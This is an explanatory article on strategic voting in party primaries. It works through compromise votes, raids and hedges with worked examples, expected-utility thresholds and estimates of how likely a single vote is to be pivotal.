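# Strategic voting in party primaries when a general election follows

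## Why a primary vote differs from a general-election vote

In a party primary, voters choose a nominee to represent the party in a later general election, rather than someone to take office. The parties' nominees form the finalist set, from which the general electorate then chooses. State and local officials run most American primaries, according to *Primary Election Types* (2025), a guide from the federal Election Assistance Commission. In presidential primaries, voters generally choose party delegates, who then pick the nominee.

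American states have held primaries since the 1890s, but party conventions controlled presidential nominations for most of the twentieth century. In 1968 the Democrats nominated Hubert Humphrey, who had not entered any primaries. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov, 2026) traces the modern American system to the protests that followed. The law also governs primaries in Chile and Argentina, while parties in France and Italy organise their own.

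Because a general election follows the primary, voting for a favorite candidate in the primary can help elect someone the voter dislikes. Game theorists and political scientists study when this happens, what the voter could have done instead, and how that alternative can go wrong.

### Types of primary

Election law decides which primary ballots a voter may cast, and so which strategies are open to them. There are five main types.

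- In a closed primary, only voters registered with a party may vote in its primary. Kentucky's is closed, under a statute that the Movement Advancement Project (2026), an American policy research group, lists with those of the other states.
- In a semi-closed primary, party members vote in their own party's contest and unaffiliated voters may pick one party's contest to vote in. Maine has this system.
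- In an open primary, any voter may take any party's ballot, but only one party's. Wisconsin voters make the choice in the privacy of the booth.
- In a blanket primary, every voter may choose among all the candidates of all the parties, with one vote per office, and the leading candidate of each party becomes its nominee. Argentina's compulsory primaries, the PASO, work this way.
- In a top-two primary, all candidates compete on one ballot and the two with the most votes advance, even if they belong to the same party. California uses it for state offices and for Congress.

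Argentina may not be an example for much longer. ABC Color's *El Senado de Argentina avanza con la suspensión de las elecciones primarias* (2026) reported that the Senate voted on 26 November 2026 to suspend the PASO for the 2027 presidential election. The vote was 43 to 29, according to El Litoral's *Diputados respaldó en comisión la reforma electoral y el Gobierno buscará sancionarla* (2026). Lower-house committees backed the bill on 2 December, and the government wants a floor vote on 15 or 16 December.

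American primary rules also change. Louisiana, long the state best known for the all-party ballot, moved its congressional elections to closed primaries in 2026 but kept the all-party ballot for statewide offices. Alaska kept its system, in which four candidates advance instead of two. Its voters refused in November 2026, for the second time, to repeal it, as Lopez (2026) reported in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*.

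Sources label types of primary differently. Ballotpedia's *Understanding primaries* uses "semi-closed" for states where unaffiliated voters may choose a party's primary. The Movement Advancement Project's *Partisanship of State Primary Election Systems* calls that arrangement "semi-open" and uses "semi-closed" for states where each party decides whom to admit. By the Movement Advancement Project's definitions, as of June 2026, 12 states had closed primaries, 16 (including Maine) had semi-open ones, 16 had open ones, three had semi-closed ones, and three put everyone in a single nonpartisan primary.

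A closed primary does not fully exclude outsiders, because voters can change their registration. In 2022, thousands of Colorado Democrats reportedly re-registered as unaffiliated so that they could vote against Representative Lauren Boebert in the Republican primary, which she won.

### Why sincerity is safe in a final between two candidates

Cleveland and colleagues give each voter a utility for every politician, a number that measures how good it would be for that voter if the politician won the general election. Nominees who lose the general election contribute nothing. The model also subtracts an amount for the effort of casting each ballot, which matters for turnout and can be set aside here.

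A sincere vote is one for the candidate the voter likes best among those on the ballot. A strategic vote is one for someone else, cast to bring about a better final result for the voter. A vote cast for someone else by mistake is not strategic, because it lacks that purpose, but a vote cast with that purpose is strategic even if it fails.

With two finalists, a voter who wants the better result has no reason to be anything but sincere. Suppose a voter prefers A to B. Let *d* be A's lead over B among everybody else's ballots, and suppose that ties go to A. Then:

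- if the voter votes for A, A wins whenever *d* is −1 or more;
- if the voter stays at home, A wins whenever *d* is 0 or more;
- if the voter votes for B, A wins only when *d* is 1 or more.

If A wins when the voter chooses B, A also wins when the voter chooses A. A vote for A also changes the result from a loss to a win for A in two other cases (*d* = 0 and *d* = −1). Giving ties to B only shifts the thresholds by one. For someone who prefers A, voting for A is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever everyone else does. The voter does not need a poll or a theory about other people to choose it.

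If a general election has three finalists and A is far behind B and C, a supporter of A may do better by voting for whichever of B and C they prefer, to avoid wasting their vote. The simplest models of primaries therefore have two parties and two finalists, so that any incentive to vote strategically must come from the primary.

### Why the argument fails one stage earlier

Like a general-election ballot, a primary ballot lists candidates, and it may list only two. But the voter is choosing between possible general-election contests, and the winner of each may be someone who is not on the primary ballot.

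Take a voter whose own party is choosing between Ames and Boyd while the rival party chooses between Cole and Dunn. The voter's utilities are 10 for Ames, 7 for Boyd, 3 for Cole and 0 for Dunn. Suppose everyone knows how each possible general election would turn out:

| | Rival party nominates Cole | Rival party nominates Dunn |
|---|---|---|
| Own party nominates Ames | Cole wins (3) | Ames wins (10) |
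| Own party nominates Boyd | Boyd wins (7) | Boyd wins (7) |

A voter can read the table by backward induction, which means solving a staged election from the last stage to the first. The voter determines who would win each possible general-election matchup, assuming that people vote sincerely in it, and assigns each matchup the utility of its winner. The voter then works out which primary ballot leads to the higher utility.

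If the rival party is certain to nominate Cole, nominating Ames leads to a Cole victory, worth 3 to the voter, while nominating Boyd leads to a Boyd victory, worth 7. A sincere vote for Ames therefore lowers the voter's payoff by 4 if it decides the primary. If the rival party is certain to nominate Dunn, either Ames or Boyd would win the general election, so a sincere vote is best. Neither vote is dominant, because the better choice depends on the other party's nomination, in which the voter may have no say, even though the voter's preferences are the same in both cases.

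Real voters have guesses about who would beat whom rather than such a table, so they have to judge a vote by its average result over those guesses. Backward induction itself is easier than it may look. In the model of Cleveland and colleagues, a full strategy includes a plan for every possible set of finalists, but a voter working out a best response can ignore most of the plan, because once the finalists are known, the voter only has to compare the few options on the general-election ballot.

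### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) first proved that voters can sometimes get a better result by misrepresenting their preferences. The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently. Such a situation must exist under any voting system in which at least three candidates could win under some combination of ballots, no single voter is a dictator, and chance plays no part. This covers practically every system in use, so switching a primary to another of these systems would not make sincere voting always the best choice.

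Each condition matters. With only two possible winners, majority rule gives nobody a reason to misrepresent, as the arithmetic above showed. A dictator, here a voter who can secure any outcome regardless of the other ballots, has no reason to lie either, and everyone else's ballot is idle. Chance offers another way out: if officials drew one ballot at random and elected the favourite named on it, honesty would be every voter's best policy, though few people would want to be governed by the result. (Drawing lots to break a tie also brings chance in, so models of primaries usually fix the order in which ties are resolved.)

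The theorem covers two elections held months apart because Gibbard proved it by way of "game forms", which are more general than a single ballot. *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the proof (Vlek 2009), defines a game form as any procedure without chance in which people's choices of plans determine an outcome, and those plans may be contingent. "Vote for Ames in the primary; in the general election vote for Ames if she is nominated and otherwise for Boyd" is such a plan. A primary and a general election therefore count as one voting rule, whose outcome is the person who takes office. In the example, four people could take office and nobody is a dictator, so the theorem applies.

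When the general election has two finalists, voting for the one they prefer cannot hurt a voter, however they voted in the primary. So if a voter can gain by voting insincerely, they can get that gain by doing so only in the primary.

The theorem shows that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but not how often they arise or whether a voter could recognise them. Vlek's slides list ignorance and integrity among the reasons why people may not manipulate a rule even when they could. Studies of American primaries have mostly found little strategic voting, including *Analysis of Crossover and Strategic Voting* (1997) and a Columbia dissertation, *The Political Behavior of Elites and Voters in U.S. Primary Elections* (2025). The theorem also applies to a single-round election with three serious candidates, so it is not an argument against primaries in particular.

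### Three strategic moves and their names

A primary voter who looks ahead to the general election can respond in three main ways. One is a compromise vote, which is a vote in one's own party's primary for a less-liked candidate who is more likely to win the general election. In the example, a vote for Boyd is a compromise vote when the rival party is going to nominate Cole.

The other two are crossover votes, cast in the primary of a party the voter does not normally support. Suppose Ames is sure of her nomination and the rival primary is close. By the table above, the voter should vote for Dunn, whom Ames would beat. This is a raid, a vote for the rival party's weaker candidate, meant to make that party lose. If the table instead showed Dunn beating Ames, the rival party would win either way, and the voter should support Cole, worth 3, to keep out Dunn, worth 0. This is a hedge, a vote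 for the rival party's least bad candidate in case that party wins.

A hedge is slightly hard to classify as sincere or strategic. The voter chooses the rival party's ballot for strategic reasons but then marks the candidate they like best on it, so the vote itself looks sincere. In a blanket primary, where the voter could have chosen their overall favourite instead, the same vote is plainly strategic.

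Researchers use several sets of terms for these strategic votes. Hillygus and Treul (2014), in *Assessing strategic voting in the 2008 US presidential primaries*, classify them by what the voter wants to happen in November. A "positive" strategic vote goes to a second choice whom the voter would be glad to see elected if the first choice is out of the running. A "negative" one goes to a candidate whom the voter wants to lose the general election. Cleveland and colleagues classify the votes by the ballot the voter casts and the motive for casting it. The two sets of terms roughly correspond.

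| Move | Hillygus and Treul | Cleveland and colleagues | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise vote | positive | honest coordination | sophisticated voting |
| Hedge | negative | honest crossover | hedging, insurance |
| Raid | negative | hostile crossover | raiding, mischievous or mischief voting |

These terms do not always match the definitions above. "Positive" voting is broader than the compromise vote because it includes abandoning a favourite who has no chance of the nomination, regardless of that candidate's prospects in the general election. "Negative" voting does not require crossing party lines. Hillygus and Treul also count a Democrat who voted for Hillary Clinton in the 2008 Democratic primary but wanted the Republican John McCain to become president. They attribute to Southwell an earlier usage that limited the term to partisans voting in the other party's contest. *Open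 primaries and crossover voting*, a game-theoretic article, defines hedging as voting for the opposite party's moderate and raiding as voting for its extremist. This agrees with the definitions above only when the extremist is the weaker candidate in the general election. Raiders usually assume that this is the case, but they are sometimes wrong.

As the example shows, a sincere primary vote can leave the voter worse off when their favourite would win the nomination but lose the election. A strategic vote can also leave the voter worse off. Someone who raids for Dunn, believing that Ames would beat him, gets 0 instead of 3 if the belief is wrong. Someone who compromises on Boyd gets 7 instead of 10 if the rival party then nominates Dunn.

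A strategic vote that helps when a few people cast it may do harm when many do. Slinko and White (2008) call this strategic overshooting in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, which studies what happens when voters with similar preferences consider the same strategic vote. For example, if enough voters skip their own party's primary to raid the other party's, their favourite could lose the nomination in their own party. The paper's main theorem shows that, under the same conditions as Gibbard's, there is always some situation in which a voter can gain from a strategic vote and be sure of ending up no worse off, however many like-minded voters join in. A voter in an actual primary still has to know whether they are in one of those situations, which also depends on how everyone else votes.

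## A four-voter election in which the sincere vote is a mistake

The choice between Ames and Boyd started from a table of assumed general election winners. Cleveland and colleagues give an example in which the voters' preferences determine the winners. It has four voters, two parties and four politicians, so a reader can check every possible ballot by hand.

### The voters and the four possible general elections

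Each candidate and voter has a position on a line from 0 to 10, like a left-right scale. Party 1 has two candidates, *a* at 10 and *b* at 6. Party 2 has *c* at 4 and *d* at 0. The voters v1, v2, v3 and v4 are at 0, 4, 6 and 10, so each has the same position as one candidate. A voter's utility is minus the distance between their position and the general-election winner's, so the best possible utility is 0 and more negative numbers are worse.

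| Voter | *a* wins | *b* wins | *c* wins | *d* wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (at 0) | −10 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| v2 (at 4) | −6 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| v3 (at 6) | −4 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| v4 (at 10) | 0 | −4 | −6 | −10 |

Each voter may vote in only one of the two primaries, and all four may vote in the general election. The candidate with the most votes wins each contest, and ties go to the candidate whose name comes first alphabetically. Voting takes no money, time or effort.

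Since voters have no reason to be insincere once there are two finalists, the utilities settle all four possible general elections.

| Finalist set | Votes for party 1's nominee | Votes for party 2's nominee | Winner | Worth to v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *c* | v4 | v1, v2, v3 | *c* | −6 |
| *a* and *d* | v3, v4 | v1, v2 | *a*, on the tie-break | 0 |
| *b* and *c* | v3, v4 | v1, v2 | *b*, on the tie-break | −4 |
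| *b* and *d* | v2, v3, v4 | v1 | *b* | −4 |

Party 1 wins with *b* against any opponent, but with *a* it wins only against *d*. Party 2 can win only if *c* faces *a*. Voter v4 likes *a* best, so v4's ideal general election is *a* against *d*.

### Two strategic votes that help v4

If everyone votes sincerely, v1 votes for *d*, v2 for *c*, v3 for *b* and v4 for *a*. Both primaries end in a 1–1 tie, and ties are broken alphabetically, so *a* and *c* become the nominees. In the general election *c* wins by 3 to 1, which is worth −6 to v4.

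None of the other three voters could have done better by changing their own vote. The winner is v2's favourite. For v1, *c* is the best result available, because *d* loses every possible general election. Voter v3 would have preferred *b*, but already voted for *b*. Only v4 made a mistake, and Cleveland and colleagues describe two ways to correct it.

One option for v4 is a compromise vote for *b*. Party 1 then nominates *b* by 2 to 0, while party 2 still nominates *c* on the tie-break. The general election is a 2–2 tie, which goes to *b*, and v4 gets −4 instead of −6.

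The other is a raid, in which v4 votes for *d* in party 2's primary and *d* beats *c* by 2 to 1. That leaves v3 as the only voter in party 1's primary, so *b* wins the nomination. In the general election *b* beats *d* by 3 to 1, and v4 again gets −4.

The example depends on the tie-breaking rule. If ties were broken in reverse alphabetical order, sincere votes would make *b* and *d* the nominees, *b* would win, and v4 could not get a better result by voting differently. Such dependence is normal in a four-voter example, since a single vote can only matter when a contest is close.

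### Staying at home works just as well

The published example covers only those two votes, but the same rules determine the result of anything else v4 could do in the primaries while the others vote sincerely.

| What v4 does | Party 1's primary | Party 2's primary | General election | Worth to v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for *a* | *a*, 1–1 | *c*, 1–1 | *c* beats *a*, 3–1 | −6 |
| Votes for *b* | *b*, 2–0 | *c*, 1–1 | *b* beats *c*, 2–2 | −4 |
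| Votes for *c* | *b*, 1–0 | *c*, 2–1 | *b* beats *c*, 2–2 | −4 |
| Votes for *d* | *b*, 1–0 | *d*, 2–1 | *b* beats *d*, 3–1 | −4 |
| Stays at home | *b*, 1–0 | *c*, 1–1 | *b* beats *c*, 2–2 | −4 |

The raid beats a sincere vote, as the paper says, but it does no better than skipping the primaries altogether, since every option except the sincere vote gives v4 −4. The gain comes from withdrawing support from *a*, who then loses the nomination to *b*. Voting for *d* then changes party 2's nominee but not the winner of the general election.

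The no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a better result by abstaining than by voting sincerely. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, notes that it cannot happen under plurality rule, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. A sincere plurality vote adds one to the total of the voter's favourite and leaves the other totals unchanged, so it can only change the winner to that favourite.

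Both stages of the four-voter example use plurality rule, but the paradox appears when one stage follows the other. A vote for *a* in the primary can only help *a*, but it only helps *a* win the nomination, and *a* then loses to *c*. If all four politicians were on a single ballot, sincere voting would give them one vote each and *a* would win on the tie-break. If v4 stayed at home, *b* would win instead, so v4 would have a good reason to vote in that election.

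Other methods that eliminate candidates in stages have the same weakness. Lepelley and Merlin (2001), in *Scoring run-off paradoxes for variable electorates*, examined it for run-off methods with three candidates. Mohsin's paper is about the single transferable vote. Under this method, voters rank the candidates, and in each round the candidate with the fewest first preferences drops out and those ballots pass to their next choice. When voters and candidates are on a line, voters near the ends are especially likely to gain by abstaining.

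The mechanism resembles v4's situation. In an election with five candidates, numbered from left to right, suppose candidate 2 drops out early and candidate 3 wins. If some far-left voters, who rank candidate 1 first, stay at home, candidate 1 may drop out before candidate 2. Candidate 1's remaining supporters then move to candidate 2, who can go on to win, and the voters who stayed at home prefer candidate 2 to candidate 3. Mohsin placed five candidates at random 100,000 times, with voters spread evenly along the line. In about 5.2% of the placements, candidate 3 won in the way this route requires, and in about 19% of those, the far-left voters could change the winner to candidate 2 by abstaining. This route to the paradox therefore occurred in roughly 1% of all placements, but there are several others. These figures do not carry over to primaries, where party membership, rather than a count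 across the whole electorate, determines which candidates compete in the first stage.

### How the options that give −4 differ

The four options that give v4 −4 are equally good only while voting is free and nobody else reacts.

Suppose that each ballot has a cost, as in the full model of Cleveland and colleagues. If v4 skips the primaries, they must vote in the general election to get *b* elected, because *c* would otherwise beat *b* by 2 to 1. If v4 raids party 2's primary, they can skip the general election, because *b* beats *d* by 2 to 1 without them. So the least costly way for v4 to get *b* elected is to cast whichever of these two ballots costs less, rather than the two ballots that the compromise vote takes.

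In return, the compromise vote protects v4 against v1, who gets −6 when *b* wins but would get −4 if *c* won. If v4 stays at home or crosses over, *b* has only v3's vote in party 1's primary. v1 can then cross over and vote for *a*, making that contest a 1–1 tie, which *a* wins. Party 2 nominates *c*, even if v4 has voted for *d*, because *d* no longer has v1's vote. In the general election *c* beats *a*, and v4 gets −6 again. If v4 votes for *b*, however, *b* has two votes and v1 cannot overturn the nomination. Nobody else can gain by changing only their own vote either, which makes v4's vote for *b*, together with the others' sincere votes, an equilibrium.

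### A variant in which the raid matters

The general election v4 most wants is *a* against *d*. Party 1 must then nominate *a*, which requires v4's vote when v3 votes for *b*, and Party 2 must nominate *d*, which also requires v4's vote. A voter limited to one primary cannot cast both votes. Cleveland and colleagues also allow for elections in which voters may vote in every party's primary. Under that rule, if the others cast the same ballots as before, v4 could vote for both *a* and *d*, and *a* would win the general election.

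With one primary per voter, the raid can benefit v4 only if *a* wins the nomination without v4's vote. Suppose we change the example so that v3 skips the primaries but still votes in the general election. If v4 also stays out of party 1's primary, nobody votes in it, so *a* and *b* tie at zero and *a* becomes the nominee by alphabetical order.

| What v4 does | Finalist set | Winner | Worth to v4 |
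|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for *a* | *a* and *c* | *c* | −6 |
| Votes for *b* | *b* and *c* | *b* | −4 |
| Votes for *c* | *a* and *c* | *c* | −6 |
| Votes for *d* | *a* and *d* | *a* | 0 |
| Stays at home | *a* and *c* | *c* | −6 |

The raid is now the best option by a wide margin, because it gets v4's favourite elected even though v4 did not vote for that candidate in the primary. Staying at home is now as bad as voting sincerely, since it no longer prevents *a* from winning the nomination. The compromise vote still gives −4.

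The result does not depend on a nominee for whom nobody voted. Suppose v3 votes for *b* again, and a fifth voter, v5, who is also at 10, votes for *a*. If v4 raids party 2's primary, v5's vote makes party 1's primary a 1–1 tie, which *a* wins, and party 2 nominates *d* by 2 to 1. In the general election, *a* beats *d* by 3 to 2. The other options for v4 give the same payoffs as in the table, and none of the general elections is a tie.

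That also means v4 and v5 must not both raid. If they do, v3's vote gives *b* the nomination, *b* beats *d*, and v4 and v5 both get −4. This is a small example of the overshooting that Slinko and White describe, although the two voters still do better than the −6 they would get if both voted for *a*.

### How sure v4 must be of v1

The raid works only because v1 also votes for *d*, which gives *d* two votes to *c*'s one. If v1 suspects a raid and votes for *c* instead, *c* wins the nomination by 2 to 1 and then beats *a*, so the raid gives v4 −6. Voting for *b* would still give v4 −4, because *b* beats *c* on the tie-break.

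| | v1 votes for *d* | v1 votes for *c* |
|---|---|---|
| v4 votes for *d* (raid) | *a* wins (0) | *c* wins (−6) |
| v4 votes for *b* (compromise) | *b* wins (−4) | *b* wins (−4) |

Let *p* be the probability, in v4's judgement, that v1 votes for *d*. The average utility of each option, weighted by these probabilities, is:

- for the raid, *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (−6), or 6*p* − 6;
- for the compromise vote, −4.

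The raid is better when 6*p* − 6 > −4, that is, when *p* > 1/3. Below 1/3, v4 should vote for *b*, and at exactly 1/3 the two votes are equally good. The fifth-voter version has the same threshold.

v4 does not need to know whether v3 will vote in the primary. In the original four-voter election, where v3 votes for *b*, the raid and the compromise vote both give −4 whichever candidate v1 supports, so their results can differ only if v3 stays away. The threshold therefore remains 1/3 however likely v3 is to vote, as long as v1's choice does not depend on v3's turnout.

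The threshold of 1/3 may be harder to meet than it seems, because v1 has good reason not to vote for *d*. If v4 raids, a vote for *d* helps elect *a*, which is worth −10 to v1, while a vote for *c* elects *c*, which is worth −4. If v4 does anything else, v1 gets the same result from either vote. Voting for *c* is therefore never worse for v1 than voting for *d*, and it is better by 6 if v4 raids. Staying at home would also defeat the raid, since *c* and *d* would then tie. By raiding, v4 is betting that v1 will vote sincerely without considering what v4 might do. How much v1 can find out before voting depends partly on the order of the primaries.

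An alert v1 could also cross over and vote for *a*, as in the original example. That would guarantee a general election between *a* and *c*. This would be bad for v4, but it doesn't affect their choice because they would get −6 whether they raided or compromised. The raid is still the better bet only if v1 is more than half as likely to vote for *d* as for *c*, which is the same 1/3 threshold applied to the cases in which v1 stays in party 2's primary.

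The threshold also depends on how much v4 likes the compromise candidate. It equals the gain from getting *b* instead of *c* divided by the gain from getting *a* instead of *c*, which here is 2/6. If *b* were worth −1 to v4 instead of −4 and nothing else changed, v4 would need to be more than 5/6 sure of v1 before raiding. If *b* were worth −5, the threshold would be 1/6. v4 ranks the candidates in the same order in all three cases. That ranking was enough to find v4's best vote when the other ballots were known, but when v4 has to guess them, it also matters how much v4 prefers one candidate to another.

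These calculations extend the published example only slightly. Cleveland and colleagues leave mixed strategies, in which voters choose between ballots at random with set probabilities, to future work. *Complexity and Behaviour in Strategic Models of Elections* (Cleveland, 2026), a summary of doctoral research, also lists as an open question how people should vote in primaries when they are unsure which candidates are viable and who would win the general election. In a real electorate, v4 would have to guess how thousands of people would vote and account for how unlikely one vote is to affect the result.

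### Honest crossover

Cleveland and colleagues mention another strategic vote, the honest crossover, in which a voter supports their favourite in the rival party's primary. They say this can also lead to a better set of finalists, but they don't work out an example.

For v4, an honest crossover is a vote for *c*. It gives −4 in the original example, but only because v4 has stopped supporting *a*; *c* would have been the nominee anyway. v4 can never gain from *c* replacing *d* as party 2's nominee. If party 1 nominates *b*, *b* wins either way, and if party 1 nominates *a*, *a* beats *d* but loses to *c*.

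The voter who can use an honest crossover is v3, who supports party 1 but is closer to *c* than to *a*. Suppose that in the five-voter version, v4 raids while the others vote sincerely. As shown above, *a* wins the general election, which is worth −4 to v3. Voting for *b* does not help v3, because v5's vote and the tie-break give *a* the nomination. If v3 crosses over to vote for *c*, party 2's primary becomes a 2–2 tie, which *c* wins. In the general election, *c* then beats *a* by 3 to 2, and v3 gets −2. No other ballot gives v3 more than −4.

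The paper's term covers both this vote and a hedge, but this vote is not quite a hedge because v3 would rather see the rival party win than *a*. The vote also defeats the raid, leaving v4 with the same −6 that a sincere vote would have brought.

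## What a primary vote is worth: the expected-utility calculation

In the four-voter example, v4 knew who would win each general election and had to guess only how v1 would vote. Most primary voters also have to guess who would win the general election. They can use the same method as v4, a probability-weighted average that economists call expected utility.

If a party nominates *x* against an opponent *y*, and *x* would win with probability *p*, the nomination is worth this much to a voter:

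*p* × (utility of *x*) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of *y*)

Owen and Grofman (2006) base their model of primaries in *Two-stage electoral competition in two-party contests* on this formula, which they take from James Coleman's 1972 work. The formula applies to a nomination in either party, so it covers hedges and raids as well as compromise votes.

### When a raid pays

Suppose the voter's own party has settled on its nominee, while the rival party is choosing between a moderate, M, and an extremist, E. The voter's own nominee is worth 1, M is worth *u_M* and E is worth *u_E*. The own nominee would beat M with probability *p_M* and E with probability *p_E*. The two possible rival nominations are then worth:

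- for M, *p_M* + (1 − *p_M*)*u_M*;
- for E, *p_E* + (1 − *p_E*)*u_E*.

A raid, here a vote for E, pays only if E's value is higher than M's. A utility scale has no natural zero, so a voter who likes E least can set *u_E* to 0. The condition becomes:

*p_E* > *p_M* + (1 − *p_M*)*u_M*

Let M be worth 0.4. This means the voter would be equally happy with M in office for certain or a gamble with a 40% chance of their own nominee and a 60% chance of E.

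| Own nominee's chance against M | Chance needed against E | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 32 points |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 8 points |

A raid can therefore make the voter's party more likely to win and still be a mistake. If the party's nominee has a 50% chance of beating M and a 60% chance of beating E, nominating E raises the party's chance of winning by ten percentage points but lowers the voter's expected utility from 0.70 to 0.60.

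An example with ten such general elections shows why, assuming that the nominee of the raider's own party would beat E whenever they would beat M. In five of the ten, that nominee beats either opponent, so the rival nomination makes no difference. In one, the nominee loses to M but beats E, so the raid gains 0.6. In the other four, the rival party wins with either candidate, and the raid loses 0.4 each time because E takes office instead of M. The gains total 0.6 and the losses total 1.6, which is an average loss of 0.10 per election.

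In terms of the rival party's chances, the condition is also 1 − *p_E* < (1 − *p_M*)(1 − *u_M*). If M is worth 0.4, nominating E must cut the rival party's chance of winning by more than 40%, for example from 0.5 to below 0.3. Whether the condition holds therefore depends largely on how heavily general-election voters penalise extreme nominees.

Below the threshold, the right crossover vote is a hedge (a vote for M), even if E is clearly the weaker candidate, as in the ten-point example. If E is the stronger candidate, the hedge is better whenever *u_M* is above 0, because M is both easier to beat and less bad in office.

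The voter who rated Ames at 10, Cole at 3 and Dunn at 0 has utilities of 1, 0.3 and 0 on this scale. If Ames is sure to lose to Cole, the voter should raid for Dunn only if Ames has more than a 30% chance of beating Dunn.

Two supporters of the same party can agree on every forecast and still have reason to cast opposite crossover votes. If their party's nominee has an even chance against M, a raid that raises that chance by ten points is justified for anyone who values M at less than 0.2. Someone who sees little difference between the rival candidates has little to lose if the raid fails.

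### When a compromise vote pays

Now let the voter's own party choose between X, the voter's favourite, who is worth 1, and Y, who is worth *u_Y*. The rival nominee is worth 0. If X would win the general election with probability *q_X* and Y with probability *q_Y*, the voter should choose Y when:

*q_Y* × *u_Y* > *q_X*

Suppose a voter values a general-election win by X, their favorite, at 1, a win by Y, the compromise candidate, at 0.8, and a loss to the other party at 0. If X would have a 35% chance of winning and Y a 50% chance, nominating Y is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and nominating X is worth 0.35, so voting for Y is better. Y would need a 43.75% chance of winning to match X.

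The better choice also depends on how bad the rival is. If the rival is worth 0.4 instead of 0, nominating X is worth 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.61, and nominating Y is worth 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.60. The voter should now support X, although neither candidate's chances have changed. With these numbers, Y is the better compromise only if the rival is worth less than a third.

Owen and Grofman describe the same pattern. If the other party's incumbent holds views far from those of a party's committed wing, that wing may give up some of its principles to nominate a moderate who can win. It sees little to gain from electing a moderate if the incumbent is already one. *How Do General Election Incentives Affect the Visible and Invisible Primary?* similarly concludes that, in American primaries, a moderate gains support only from people who think moderation greatly improves the party's chances and who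 don't much prefer the extreme candidate.

In many House races, these voters can base their estimates on a known opponent because incumbents rarely lose primaries. Only eight of the 399 incumbents who ran for re-election in 2020 did. If the opponent is uncertain, the voter has to work out X's and Y's values against each possible opponent, then average each candidate's values, giving more weight to likelier opponents.

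If a voter likes one of their own party's candidates less than the rival party's, that candidate becomes a more attractive nominee the less likely they are to win the general election. Owen and Grofman give the example of a left-party voter at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a right-party incumbent at 0.51. This voter would rather their party nominate a hopeless candidate at 0.01 than a more competitive one at 0.35, because they are content with the incumbent. Owen and Grofman assume that such voters are too few to change the result of a primary, and expect many of them to switch parties eventually.

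### The chance of casting a pivotal vote

None of these values matters unless the vote is pivotal. Let π be the probability that it is. Compared with staying at home, a vote for M in the rival primary is worth π × (M's value − E's value), and a vote for E is worth the same amount with the opposite sign. Changing π makes the gain or loss larger or smaller but never changes which vote is better, so a voter already holding the rival party's ballot can ignore it. (With three or more serious candidates, each pair has its own chance of a tie, and π no longer cancels so neatly.)

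A voter deciding which primary to enter does need to estimate π. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, gives a lower bound for elections between two candidates:

π ≥ 2*p_u*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of other voters and *p_u* is the underdog's chance of winning. Ord assumes that the probability distribution of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% mark therefore has no peak, so the probabilities on that side never fall as the share gets closer to 50%. That side has a total probability of at least *p_u*, spread over about *n*/2 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as any of them, so its probability is at least their average, which gives a lower bound of about 2*p_u*/*n*. This bound is 1/*n* in an even contest, 1/(5*n*) if the underdog has a 10% chance and 1/(50*n*) if the chance is 1%.

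In lopsided elections, π can be far below 1/*n*. Gelman (2024) points out in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that a tie in California's presidential vote is much less likely than 1 in 20 million, even though fewer than 20 million people were likely to vote. Ord's bound allows for this because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

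Some older models give much more extreme values of π because they treat each voter as an independent draw with the same known probability of supporting a candidate. As Ord explains, this makes the forecast vote share extremely precise in a large electorate. If the probability is exactly 50%, π is about 1/√*n*. If it is 50.5%, π in an American presidential election falls to roughly 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. Allowing for uncertainty about that probability brings π back to around 1/*n*.

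*The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* found that about one in 100,000 votes in congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote.

### Which primary to enter

A voter who may vote in only one party's primary should compare the total expected value of voting in each primary. For each contest on a ballot, they multiply π by the gap in value between the candidates, then add up the products. The table shows this comparison, using Ord's lower bound as a rough estimate of π. The Senate gaps are the same as in the examples above, 0.05 for the compromise vote and 0.10 for the hedge.

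| Contest | Voters | Underdog's chance | π | Gap in value | Worth of the vote, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, Senate | 60,000 | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Own party, state legislature | 4,000 | 40% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Rival party, Senate | 50,000 | 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

The rival party has no contest for the state legislature. Its ballot paper is therefore worth 2.0 millionths to the voter, against 1.3 for their own party's, so the voter should cross over. For the Senate alone, crossing over would be worth four times as much as staying. The legislative contest makes up most of the difference because so few people vote in it. If the voter cared more about its outcome, with a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.004, their own party's ballot would be worth 2.5 millionths and they should stay.

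The primary rules change this calculation. In a blanket primary, the voter could hedge in the Senate contest and still vote in their own party's legislative primary. In a closed primary, the voter has to choose a party when registering, perhaps before knowing which contests will be close. *Open primaries and crossover voting* models voters' uncertainty about how many others will take part in each primary.

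Voters give up little by crossing over when their favourite is already safe. Hillygus and Treul attribute the incentive to cross over in 2008 to one party's race being settled while the other's was still contested. John McCain secured enough delegates for the Republican nomination on 4 March, while Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton competed until the last Democratic primary. McCain's supporters could then take a Democratic ballot without losing any influence over the Republican presidential nomination, although they still gave up their vote in their party's other contests.

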